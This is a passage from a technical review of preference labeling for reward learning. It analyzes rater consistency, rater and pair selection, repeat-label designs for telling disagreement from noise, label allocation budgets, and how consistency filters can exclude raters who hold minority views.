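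A rater with β = 0 answers at random, and a rater with a very large β almost always picks the response with the higher score. A low β may reflect haste or a lack of relevant knowledge, although many papers call β "rationality".

The factor β² appears because β multiplies z in the model. A label from a rater with β = 3 gives as much information about θ as a label from a rater with β = 1 on a pair with three times the feature difference.

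Labels determine only the products βθ. Doubling every β and halving θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the designer has to fix the scale, for example by setting one rater's β to 1.

### Why the most consistent rater can reveal less

The table shows β²p(1 − p) for two pairs, one with a score gap of 2 and one with a gap of 0.2.

| Consistency β | Chance of picking the better response, gap 2 | Information, gap 2 | Information, gap 0.2 |
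|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.110 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.022 | 2.06 |

On the close pair, p(1 − p) stays near 0.25 whichever rater answers, so information grows almost in proportion to β². On the pair with a gap of 2, the rater with β = 3 gives only about a fifth as much information as the rater with β = 1. The less consistent rater, with β = 1, gives more information than the other once the gap exceeds 1.32. Since β and z enter the formula in the same way, the earlier result for a single feature also applies here, and the best β is about 2.4 divided by the gap. A rater with that β picks the better response about 92% of the time.

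This result applies only to estimating the size of the gap. For learning which response is better, the rater with β = 3 is far more useful, being right 99.8% of the time, compared with 88% for the rater with β = 1. A majority vote would need nine raters with β = 1 to match that accuracy.

A more consistent rater can provide more information about which response is better but less about the size of the gap. If a developer knows that two responses differ by 2 but not which is better, the expected information gain from one label is 0.98 bits when the rater's β is 3 and 0.47 bits when it is 1. If the developer instead knows which response is better but not whether the gap is 1 or 3, the gain is 0.024 bits when β is 3 and 0.072 bits when it is 1. The less consistent rater is three times as informative about the size of the gap, although both amounts are small.

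The best decision can depend on how much more valuable one option is than another, even when their ranking stays the same. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that recommends conferences to a student. ICLR offers 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, while ICML offers 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. Benchmark papers have a relevance of 5 and theory papers 1. If application papers have a relevance of 8, ICLR is the better choice, with an average of 6.6 against 5.6. If their relevance is 6, ICML is better, with 5.2 against 5.0. The order of the three types is the same in both cases, so the program has to learn how large the gaps are.

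The program can consult three professors, with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The most consistent professor (β = 50) would almost always choose an application paper over a benchmark paper, whether the gap was 1 or 3. Freedman and colleagues point out that the professor with β = 0.01 can therefore be more informative. That is correct, but this professor would choose the application paper 50.25% of the time when the gap was 1 and 50.75% when it was 3. Telling these rates apart by two standard errors takes about 40,000 answers, compared with about 16 from a moderately noisy rater with β = 1.

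Another limit on the value of inconsistent raters is that the designer has to know β to measure the gap between two responses. An 88% success rate implies a gap of 2 if β is 1 but 4 if β is 0.5. More labels from that rater won't show which gap is right, although the winner is the same in both cases.

The second limit is that a designer can often change the pair instead of the rater. A rater with β = 3 who sees a pair with one third of the feature difference gives exactly the same information as a rater with β = 1 who sees the original pair. If the pool contains such closer pairs, the designer never needs a less consistent rater's errors. The case for using a less consistent rater is strongest when the pool has only lopsided pairs, or when that rater charges less.

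### Choosing raters in simulations

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022), among the first studies of rater selection, let β depend on the question, so that each rater is reliable near their own specialty and less reliable elsewhere. Some comparisons fall outside everyone's specialty. The study trained simulated robots with labels from four artificial raters and tested whether to ask a rater at random or the one with the highest β for each comparison.

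On a walking task, the average final reward rose from 259 to 890. On a pole-balancing task, it rose from 396 to 756, but the standard deviations were above 330 with only five runs, so this result is much less certain. In both tests, the algorithm that chose raters was given every β in advance, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say would not be feasible with real people.

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) replaced the highest-β rule with one based on expected error. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights. For a given comparison, it calculates how much error would remain, on average, after an answer from each rater, and asks the rater whose answer would leave the least error.

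They tested the rule on restaurants described by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. They used 21 simulated raters, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and 100 randomly chosen comparisons. Choosing raters by the rule gave more accurate estimates of the weights than always asking the most consistent rater, asking a random one, or always asking the rater with β = 1. The rule selected consistent raters first and less consistent ones later, because the learner first had to find out which restaurant was better and only later by how much.

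The setup favored inconsistent raters. With the ranges that Barnett and colleagues used for weights and features, the score gap between two random restaurants has a standard deviation of about 30. At that gap, even a rater with β = 1 essentially never makes a mistake. The formula gives a best β of 0.08, which is lower than any rater's except the one who answered at random. Choosing closer pairs would have made the consistent raters more useful.

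### What an answer is worth

Freedman and colleagues add a price for each rater. At each step, their program either acts on what it has learned or pays a rater to make a comparison. They call this problem a hidden utility bandit because the program never observes the rewards it earns and can learn about them only from raters. Their algorithm plans several steps ahead, so it can compare the price of an answer with the benefit of better decisions later.

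In simulations of the conference problem, this algorithm earned the highest average reward, and it did much better when it could choose the professor than when the professor was chosen at random. The comparison with simpler methods is less convincing because the fixed-schedule methods relied on the professor with β = 0.01, and none of them always asked the professor with β = 50.

Their other case study evaluates COVID-19 vaccines, using three kinds of test instead of human raters. A symptom survey has an estimated β of 0.36 and costs $1.20, an antigen test has a β of 1.32 and costs $42, and a PCR test has a β of 2.54 and costs $62. Dividing β²p(1 − p) by the price gives the information per dollar, here multiplied by 100.

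| Test | Information per $100, near-tie | Information per $100, gap 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 2.70 | 2.22 |
| Antigen | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| PCR | 2.60 | 0.02 |

For near-ties, the value of an answer is proportional to β², the square of the rater's consistency, so a rater who is twice as consistent is worth four times the price. The PCR test costs about 50 times as much as the survey and is about 50 times as informative, so the two give almost the same information per dollar. At a gap of 2.5, however, the survey gives more than 100 times as much information per dollar about the size of the gap as the PCR test does.

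The planning algorithm identified the best vaccine with few tests. Vaccinating at every step without testing earned slightly more reward on average, because each test reduced the reward, but it did not identify the best vaccine.

### Learning who is consistent

All of these calculations need a value of β for each rater. Freedman and colleagues estimate it by giving raters the same comparison. The log odds of picking the better response equal β times the gap, so a rater who is right 95% of the time (log odds of 3) is three times as consistent as one who is right 73% of the time (log odds of 1). In simulations with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, though Freedman and colleagues call this accurate.

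People are also likely to remember an earlier answer, so asking one person the same question a hundred times would not give a hundred independent labels, and the designer has to use many different pairs. Even if the true gap in each pair were known, one label could provide at most 0.44/β² of information about β, by the same calculation as before. Estimating a rater's β with a standard error of 10% of its value therefore takes at least 228 labels from that rater. With 25 labels, the standard error is at least 30%.

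*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) fits a reliability score to each rater in two public preference datasets. In MultiPref, the scores average 0.646, and those below 0.4 come mainly from people who labeled very few pairs, so dropping everyone below 0.4 would mostly remove people we know little about. In HelpSteer2, which had a small group of raters, the scores range from 0.479 to 0.699.

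A prior distribution can keep estimates of rater reliability away from the extremes. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) uses one when fitting a separate coefficient for each rater and each dimension of emotion. It describes the result as a model estimate of reliability rather than an independent measure of accuracy. The distinction matters for questions of feeling or taste, which have no answer key.

Reliable and unreliable raters may not form distinct groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each person's answers varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Most people varied less than a random baseline, and their inconsistency formed a continuous range with no separate cluster of unreliable raters. This supports weighting raters by their consistency rather than excluding those below a threshold.

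### Selecting the pair and the rater together

The best rater depends on the pair, so choosing raters and pairs separately can miss good combinations. Liu and colleagues, whose pair selection was discussed earlier, designed their method to choose both at once. It gives each rater a separate β for each topic, such as law or music. They present varying β by topic as an advance over earlier work on rater selection, although Daniels-Koch and Freedman had already let β vary with the question.

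The algorithm repeats the D-optimal step from the section on design criteria, with an extra factor of β². It starts with some labels from several topics and raters, then repeatedly picks the pair and rater with the largest β²p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z, where H is the information matrix of the labels so far. With 10,000 pairs and 20 raters, it computes 200,000 values per label. In the simulation below, choosing 1,000 labels one at a time took about 1,000 seconds, compared with 28 seconds in batches of 50.

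Liu and colleagues prove three main results. The first is that the most consistent rater is not always the most informative, because raising β increases β² but can reduce p(1 − p). This theorem does not support their conclusion that questions about law should not go only to lawyers because people from other fields can add valuable insights. In the model, a person from another field has the same values as a lawyer and no additional knowledge, and is useful only because their mistakes reveal how large a gap is.

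The second theorem states that, as the number of labels T grows, the errors in the estimated weights approach a normal distribution with covariance M⁻¹/T, where M is the information matrix of the D-optimal design over all combinations of pair and rater. The determinant of M is at least as large as it would be if the designer chose only the pairs or only the raters. This follows almost directly from the definition, since joint selection has more options. The harder part of the proof is showing that a design based on changing estimates of θ still approaches the best one.

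The third theorem bounds how far the responses chosen with the finished reward model fall short of the best ones. Liu and colleagues rank responses cautiously, by the lowest expected score that is still plausible given the labels. The average shortfall is then at most of order √(d/T) for d features, up to logarithmic factors. All three results assume that the designer knows every β.

The five-feature simulation described earlier had five topics and 20 raters, with β drawn evenly between 0 and 2. The table adds rater selection to the results for 1,000 labels chosen one at a time. The last column uses D-efficiency to convert the reported variances into the number of labels needed for equal precision.

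| What the method chooses | Error in θ | Labels needed, relative to joint selection |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and rater | 1.25 | 1 |
| Pair only | 1.48 | 1.5 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 3.4 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 8.1 |

Choosing pairs saves more labels than choosing raters, but choosing both works best. The saving from choosing raters is about what one would expect from simply finding consistent people, because β² averages 1.33 for a random rater and about 3.6 for the best of 20.

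The simulation can't show much benefit from using less consistent raters. Under the setup's formulas, the true score gap averages about 0.27 and never exceeds 1.6. With gaps this small and no β above 2, the most consistent rater is the most informative on nearly every pair. Liu and colleagues did not compare their method with one that chooses pairs by D-optimality and always asks the most consistent rater. That simpler method might have done equally well.

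They also report that a wider range of β leads to better decisions. Their ranges were 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and 0 to 3, so the widest one also contained the most consistent raters. Those raters may account for all of the improvement, rather than the variety.

In a robustness test, the results remained stable when random errors of up to 3 were added to the β values used for selection. All the errors were positive, so the test does not cover raters whose consistency the designer underestimates. It also does not cover a wrong β in the model fitted to the labels, which is a more serious problem because it would bias the estimate of θ.

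### The test on PRISM

The most realistic test of joint selection used PRISM. Liu and colleagues took the first turn of each conversation and treated the response with the higher human score as preferred, which gave 42,306 comparisons. They grouped the raters into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics, so β had 308 values. The budget was 5,000 labels.

The table adds joint selection, rater selection and APO to the PRISM results given earlier. Each figure is the average score, out of 100, that people had given the responses the reward model chose.

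| What the method chooses | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and rater | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Rater only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Pair only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Pair only, by APO | 66.19 | 66.12 |
| Neither | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Joint selection beat random selection by 1.03 points with the smaller batches and 0.51 with the larger ones. The reported p-values are 0.00008 and 0.003, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gains are small. The other results are harder to explain. Choosing only the pairs did worse than random selection with both batch sizes, and APO did much worse. With batches of 100, choosing only the raters also did slightly worse than random selection, although choosing both raters and pairs did better.

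The reward models also had to identify the preferred response in public benchmarks. With batches of 50, models trained using joint selection were right on 91% of an easy set of general questions, compared with 79% for random selection. On six sets of programming questions, their accuracy was 56% to 63%, compared with 53% to 58% for random selection.

How far these results apply to real raters depends on where the training labels came from. Each person in PRISM scored the responses in their own conversations, so if the algorithm assigns one of those comparisons to a cluster other than that person's, no recorded answer exists. Liu and colleagues describe the labels both as the preferences implied by the human scores and as random draws with the probabilities in their model. They do not explain how a newly assigned cluster would answer.

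If the labels were random draws from the fitted model, the simulated raters shared one set of weights and had exactly the β values the method assumed. The test would then show that joint selection works when its assumptions are true, and real people would be involved only in the final scoring. If the labels were the recorded preferences, the raters were real, but the algorithm could not freely match them with pairs.

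A supplementary experiment avoids this ambiguity by using three language models as raters, since a language model can answer any comparison. Joint selection again gave the most accurate reward model on the Anthropic and UltraFeedback data. But these raters were not people. The fitted β values also had to add up to the same total for each rater, so the experiment mainly tested whether the method could match raters with the topics they handled best.

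The 5,000 labels also exclude those needed to estimate the β values and an initial θ. Liu and colleagues made these estimates beforehand and then treated β as known, but a developer starting without data would have to buy labels for that step too. To set the scale, Liu and colleagues fixed β at 1 on the first topic for all 14 clusters. One fixed value would have been enough, so fixing the other 13 assumes that every cluster is equally consistent on that topic.

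Finally, the experiment had only about 1.6 labels for each of its 3,072 weights. With fewer than two labels per weight, some choice of weights can usually reproduce every label exactly. Logistic regression then has no best estimate without a penalty or limit on the weights, because larger weights always fit slightly better and push the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1. The estimate of p(1 − p) therefore depends heavily on the penalty or limit. The algorithm uses this estimate to determine when a less consistent rater would be more informative, so the gain on PRISM is weak evidence for that part of the theory, even if joint selection is useful for other reasons.

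### When a different view looks like noise

Every method in this section assumes that raters share the same θ. Barnett and colleagues leave raters with different tastes to future work, and Freedman and colleagues limit their model to raters with the same values. If θ differs between raters, the model can only fit a person who keeps choosing the "wrong" response by assigning them a low β.

The religious and secular raters from the previous section value warmth equally but weight religious content in opposite directions. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are secular and the shared weights match theirs. When two responses differ only in religious content, by 1, each group picks the response it favors 88% of the time. The religious raters are just as reliable as the secular ones, but they pick the response that the shared weights score higher only 12% of the time. If β can't be negative, the best fit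 for them is therefore β = 0, the same as for a rater who picks at random.

Letting β vary by topic makes this worse. The religious raters keep a β of 1 when responses differ only in warmth but get a β of 0 when they differ in religious content. A label with β = 0 carries no information in the model, so the design stops assigning them comparisons on the one subject where their views differ from other raters'.

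With a single β per person, the penalty also applies to other topics. If one comparison in ten is about religious content and the rest are about warmth, a religious rater's fitted β is about 0.42 instead of 1. The design then gives their answer on any close pair, including one about warmth, less than a fifth of the weight it gives a secular rater's.

Allowing β to be negative would not help. The fitted value on religious content would be −1, and the model would count each religious rater's vote for a religious answer as evidence that people prefer the secular one.

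This changes the reward model. If all 100 people answer and their labels count equally, 73% of the votes go to the secular response, which implies a score gap of 1.0. If only the 80 secular raters answer, the share rises to 88% and the gap to 2.0. The model then predicts a stronger preference for secular answers, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model β as a function of characteristics such as demographics. This reduces the number of labels needed from each person, but if a group holds a minority view, its new members could wrongly be given a low β before they have answered anything.

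Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of β may exclude the perspectives of some groups, and they suggest auditing the estimates and setting fairness limits on how often each group is asked. Without such limits, a biased estimate is hard to correct, because a method that estimates β once never revises it, and a method that updates β gets no new labels from the people it has stopped asking.

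## Disagreement, error and answers with no opinion behind them

A fitted β shows how often a rater departs from the shared scores, but not why. The rater may have made a mistake, such as misreading a response, may want something different from other people, or may have no settled view and have answered only because the form required a choice. Collecting more labels averages out mistakes, but it can't resolve a real difference in taste. If raters have no opinion, the developer probably asked the wrong question.

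### Why a split vote has several explanations

In the earlier example, 1,000 raters split 500 to 500 on a pair of responses. Let pⱼ be the fraction of the time that rater j would pick the first response if asked afresh many times. When a developer draws raters at random and asks each of them once, every label favors the first response with the same probability, the average of pⱼ over the population. The number of votes for the first response therefore follows a binomial distribution that depends only on this average, so a million raters would reveal no more about how pⱼ varies between people than a thousand would.

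A second answer from the same rater does reveal something about this variation. The chance that the two answers agree is

E[pⱼ² + (1 − pⱼ)²] = 1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄) + 2Var(pⱼ),

where p̄ is the average of pⱼ. At an even split this equals 0.5 + 2Var(pⱼ).

| Explanation of the 50:50 split | Chance of picking the first response | Same answer on a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% for everyone | 50% |
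| One response is better, but nobody notices | 50% for everyone | 50% |
| Two opposed camps whose members sometimes slip | 88% in one half, 12% in the other | 79% |
| Two opposed camps whose members never slip | 100% in one half, 0% in the other | 100% |

Asking the same raters to judge a pair again can distinguish opposed camps from indifference, but it can't distinguish indifference from a difference between the responses that every rater overlooks. Detecting an overlooked difference takes other evidence, such as whether raters start to agree when they have more time or when an expert points the difference out.

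In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons between pairs of responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. People who pick their favorite 80% of the time would be expected to match their earlier choices at this rate, if every change was a switch to the other response. Agreement was 74% when the rater had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The 59% comes from only 29 comparisons, so chance alone could explain it.

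Raters can be more consistent with themselves on other kinds of judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then later scored some pairs again in reversed order. Every repeated score was within one point of the original, but two different raters came that close in only 78% of comparisons of overall similarity. Much of the disagreement therefore probably reflected lasting differences between raters. Reversing the order helps because a rater who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent.

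Labels on different pairs can provide the same evidence without the risk that raters remember their earlier answers. Suppose two prompts each have a religious and a secular answer of equal quality. If everyone is indifferent, half the raters will choose the same kind of answer both times. If there are two camps whose members pick their favored kind 88% of the time, 79% of raters will choose the same kind both times. With 12 raters, the expected difference between these rates is two standard errors. In this example, 24 labels can distinguish indifference from disagreement, which 1,000 single answers cannot do, but the designer has to know which pairs pose the same choice.

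*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) looks for contradictions among a rater's choices. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. This check needs no repeated questions, but it is weak, because a rater who answers at random contradicts themselves on only a quarter of all triples. A contradiction may also be sincere, for example if the rater judged two pairs by grammar and the third by fluency.

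Changing the answer form can help too. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers the possibility that a forced choice hides answers that are not really for either side. An "about the same" option lets indifferent raters say so. For graded scales, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an Opposition Index:

2 × min(share at the low end, share at the high end) × (1 − share in the middle).

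The index is 1 when half the raters choose each end of the scale and 0 when everyone chooses the middle. Raters with no opinion who pick an end at random also produce a high value, so repeats are still useful.

### What the design must contain

A design that can tell these cases apart needs three things:

- **Overlap between raters.** Several people must label the same comparison. Otherwise, the designer can't tell whether two raters disagree or simply saw different comparisons.
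- **Repeats within a rater.** Some people must answer the same comparison again after a delay. Otherwise, slips look the same as firm views about that particular pair.
- **Enough pairs per rater.** Each person must label several comparisons, including some that pose the same choice. Otherwise, a general taste looks the same as a reaction to one pair.

With such a design, researchers can still mistake a difference in interpretation for a difference in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, and they might agree completely if the instructions were clearer. Interviews with a few raters can uncover this problem.

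### More raters per comparison or more comparisons

Overlap uses up labels that could have gone to new comparisons. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer a new model's responses to an old model's. The variance of a label has three parts. The item part, σ²ᵢ, arises because some prompts favor the new model. The rater part, σ²ᵣ, arises because some people generally like its style more. The residual, σ²ₑ, contains slips and reactions to particular pairs. If N comparisons each get labels from K people, and R people in total share the work equally, the variance of the average is

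σ²ᵢ/N + σ²ᵣ/R + σ²ₑ/(NK).

The table applies this formula to a budget of 3,000 labels. A yes-or-no label near an even split has a variance of 0.25. The example assigns 0.05 of this to items, 0.02 to raters and 0.18 to the residual.

| Comparisons (N) | Raters per comparison (K) | Raters in total (R) | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.7 |
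| 600 | 5 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 4.4 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

With 100 raters, asking five people about each comparison instead of one raises the standard error only from 1.7 to 1.9 points, so moderate overlap does little harm. Using 10 raters instead of 100 does far more harm, even with the same number of labels, because the rater term depends on how many people take part, not on how many see each comparison.

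The best allocation depends on the sizes of the three parts, which a pilot can estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this approach to tests of language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as an allocation based on the estimated sizes. The same calculation applies to human raters, though the proportions may differ.

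### How the aim changes the advice

New comparisons are usually better than extra labels on old ones for finding out which of two reward models predicts the winner more often. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, one label per item is best for identifying the better of two binary classifiers. If each rater gives the correct label 75% of the time, a majority vote of three is correct 84% of the time, which makes the better classifier's expected lead 1.375 times as large. Labeling three times as many items instead reduces the standard error by a factor of √3, about 1.73. The gain from a three-rater vote never exceeds 1.5, so additional items help more. This calculation gives only the intuition, and the proof uses large deviations theory. A search over nearly five billion combinations of settings also favored single labels for smaller budgets.

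Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that most of the rater population would give, so a pair that divides people exactly in half has no correct label. They make exceptions to their advice to collect one label per item when a developer needs a classifier's exact accuracy, when unlabeled items are expensive, or when label errors favor the worse classifier. They recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample to learn what the disagreement means, then switching to single labels. Their theorem covers comparing finished classifiers, not training them, although they cite evidence that labeling more items once each also works better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels.

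A developer who wants to know how people divide on each item needs more raters per item. At an even split, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five raters and 5 points with 100. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a dataset in which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on about 10 labels per item achieved 87 to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the shares of answers. Learning which items divide people took about 20 to 50 labels per item. Kohli used the same training items throughout, so the experiment does not show whether spending the budget for 50 labels per item on five times as many items, with 10 labels each, would have worked better.

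The case for many raters per item is strongest when a test compares a model with the whole range of human answers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated such tests and found that 5 to 10 answers per item were too few for many measures. With a fixed budget, up to 100 answers per item could give more reproducible results. The simulation treated every answer as coming from a different person.

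Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped that assumption. They resampled DICES, in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in two ways, either drawing raters separately for each conversation or keeping each person's answers together across conversations. They then measured how many labels a test needed to distinguish a simulated model that answered like the raters from one with 30% of its answers randomly disturbed. For mean absolute error, which compares the distributions of answers, the best number of raters per conversation was 40 when raters were drawn separately and 100 when each person's answers were kept together. With a total of 1,000 labels either way, the second design had 100 people judge only 10 conversations.

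The best number of raters depends on the dataset and the metric, so this result doesn't mean that every item needs 100 people. For accuracy, which uses only the most common answer, the best number stayed at 40. On a dataset of toxic comments, it rose from 9 to 20 for mean absolute error but stayed at 1 for accuracy. The largest number the researchers tried was 100, so the best value for DICES could be higher. More importantly, every rater in the simulated DICES design judges every conversation, so K and R are equal. A design with one rater per conversation then has only one rater in total, and the rater term in the variance formula becomes very large. The simulation shows that having many raters helps, but it doesn't test a design in which 1,000 people each judge a different conversation.

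The result of 40 for accuracy seems to contradict Dorner and Hardt, but the two studies model the systems under test differently. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one fixed answer to each item. In Pandita and colleagues' simulation, each model also gives K answers to each item and the most common one counts, so a larger K reduces the noise in both the models' and the raters' answers.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) provides evidence for spreading labels across items. The study used emotion labels on lines of dialogue, most of which had three raters, and measured how well some raters' labels predicted another rater's label. The table shows the reduction in prediction loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

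| Dataset | Gain from the first known label | Gain from the second known label |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.583 | 0.221 |
| M3ED | 0.578 | 0.184 |
| EmoWOZ | 0.180 | 0.069 |

The second label adds 32 to 38% as much as the first. In a separate budget simulation, Wen and colleagues compared spreading labels evenly with putting three labels on some lines and none on the rest. The even spread did better in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. But this simulation predicted the labels on the *next* line of dialogue, and Wen and colleagues say their results are not a universal rule. An even spread naturally does well when every line needs a forecast, because the alternative leaves some lines with no labels.

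A compromise is to collect more labels only on items where raters disagree, as Zhang and Çöltekin suggest, but those items are hard to identify in advance. Their models predicted disagreement from the text of offensive, hateful and toxic comments, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.45 between predicted and actual variance. For items with a true Opposition Index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Wen and colleagues also had mixed results with a learned rule for allocating labels, which beat an even spread on IEMOCAP and M3ED but not on EmoWOZ. A safer approach is to collect a few labels on each item and then add more where those labels disagree.

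### Answers with no opinion behind them

All these allocations assume that a label reflects some preference. Survey researchers have doubted this since 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. He called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference still gives some information about what a person cares about, but it may change if the question is reworded.

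Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM. They found 44 cases in which a person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The 44 cases were selected because their scores were inconsistent, so the proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are among PRISM's labels.

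Wording had a similar effect on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, which run from 0 to 100. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rephrased version. The test used only three such pairs of prompts, so the percentage could be quite different for other pairs.

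Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, which reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The errors had not canceled out, because more consistent raters also tended to give higher harm ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave an average rating 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering.

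### What a consistency filter removes

The flipped verdicts show that filtering affects the outcome, but they don't show that it makes the verdicts more accurate. The PluriHarms measure is based on how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, but prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who carefully distinguishes a dangerous request from a harmless one may therefore look less consistent than someone who rates both at 100. The filter could be removing careful raters with a more permissive view along with careless ones.

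Filters that measure agreement with other people are the most likely to exclude minorities. In the earlier example, such a filter would remove nearly all the religious raters, who disagree with the secular majority about religious content. A filter that checks whether raters repeat their own answers would affect both groups equally, because members of each give the same answer twice 79% of the time.

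Even a filter based on how consistently raters answer repeated questions can remove one side of a disagreement if that side has milder preferences. Suppose half the raters pick a short answer 95% of the time and the other half pick a long one 70% of the time. Overall, 62.5% of the votes go to the short answer. Raters in the first group repeat their answer 90.5% of the time, and those in the second 58%. Excluding raters who repeat their answer less than 70% of the time, even with perfectly measured repeat rates, would remove everyone with a real but weaker preference for the long answer and raise the short answer's share of the vote to 95%.

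Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms raters. This is some evidence that the filter did not target a particular demographic group, but it removed more judgments on one side of the harm question than on the other. They warn that filtering "may discard valid signal along with noise", and they leave open whether it improves the reward model.

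One recommendation is to repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and to collect at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 15 repeats give an imprecise measure of consistency. If raters must match their earlier answers on 70% of those 15 repeats, about one in five raters whose true rate is 79% would fail, while 6% of people answering at random would pass.

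With these numbers, each person also has to label roughly 190 to 400 items, so a budget of 3,000 labels would cover only 8 to 16 people, although using more raters would be better according to the variance formula. A developer who needs to know only how much of the disagreement is stable can avoid this conflict by measuring the average repeat rate across the whole pool. If 1,000 raters each repeat one comparison, that average has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, and the developer doesn't have to judge or exclude anyone.

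## Allocating labels among groups with different preferences

If repeated labels show that raters hold stable opposing views, a single θ can only average them. The designer can instead give each group its own weights, such as θ₁ for the religious raters in the earlier example and θ₂ for the secular raters, so that nobody gets a low β for disagreeing. The labeling budget stays the same, so the designer has to decide how many labels each group gets.

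### One block per group

Suppose there are K groups with d weights each, stacked into one vector of length Kd. A religious rater's answer depends only on θ₁, so the feature difference for that label is z in the first d positions and zero elsewhere. With two groups, the information matrix M has two blocks on its diagonal, w₁M₁ and w₂M₂, where wₖ is group k's share of the labels and Mₖ is the average information in one of its labels. Because the off-diagonal blocks are zero, labels from secular raters provide no information about the religious raters' weights.

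The determinant of such a matrix is the product of the determinants of its blocks, and multiplying a d × d matrix by w multiplies its determinant by wᵈ. Therefore

log det M = d Σₖ log wₖ + Σₖ log det Mₖ.

The two sums are separate problems, so the designer can choose pairs for each group with the methods described earlier, then choose the shares wₖ. The best pairs may well differ between groups. In the earlier example, both groups give warmth a weight of 1, but religious raters give religious content a weight of 2 and secular raters give it −2. Suppose one response leads by 2 on warmth and trails by 1 on religious content. Religious raters then split evenly, but 98% of secular raters pick that response. A label on this pair from a religious rater therefore carries 14 times as much information as one from a secular rater.

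### How the target sets the shares

To compare allocations, we estimate one number per group, such as the share of its members who prefer the first of two responses. We assume that every label costs the same and has the same variance v. If group k receives a share wₖ of the T labels, the variance of its estimate is v/(wₖT).

If the target is the population average, each group's estimate counts in proportion to its share of the population, gₖ. The variance of the average is (v/T) Σ gₖ²/wₖ. Both the gₖ and the wₖ add up to 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

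1 = (Σ gₖ)² ≤ (Σ gₖ²/wₖ)(Σ wₖ) = Σ gₖ²/wₖ,

with equality only when wₖ = gₖ. The best allocation is therefore proportional to group size.

D-optimality instead maximizes Σ log wₖ. Because the logarithm is concave, this sum is largest when every share equals 1/K. Minimizing the largest group variance gives the same allocation, since the group with the fewest labels has the largest variance, and the smallest share is as large as possible when all shares are equal.

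Another reasonable target, between these two, is the average variance per person when a model serves each person according to their own group's estimate. This variance is (v/T) Σ gₖ/wₖ, and it is smallest when the shares wₖ are proportional to √gₖ.

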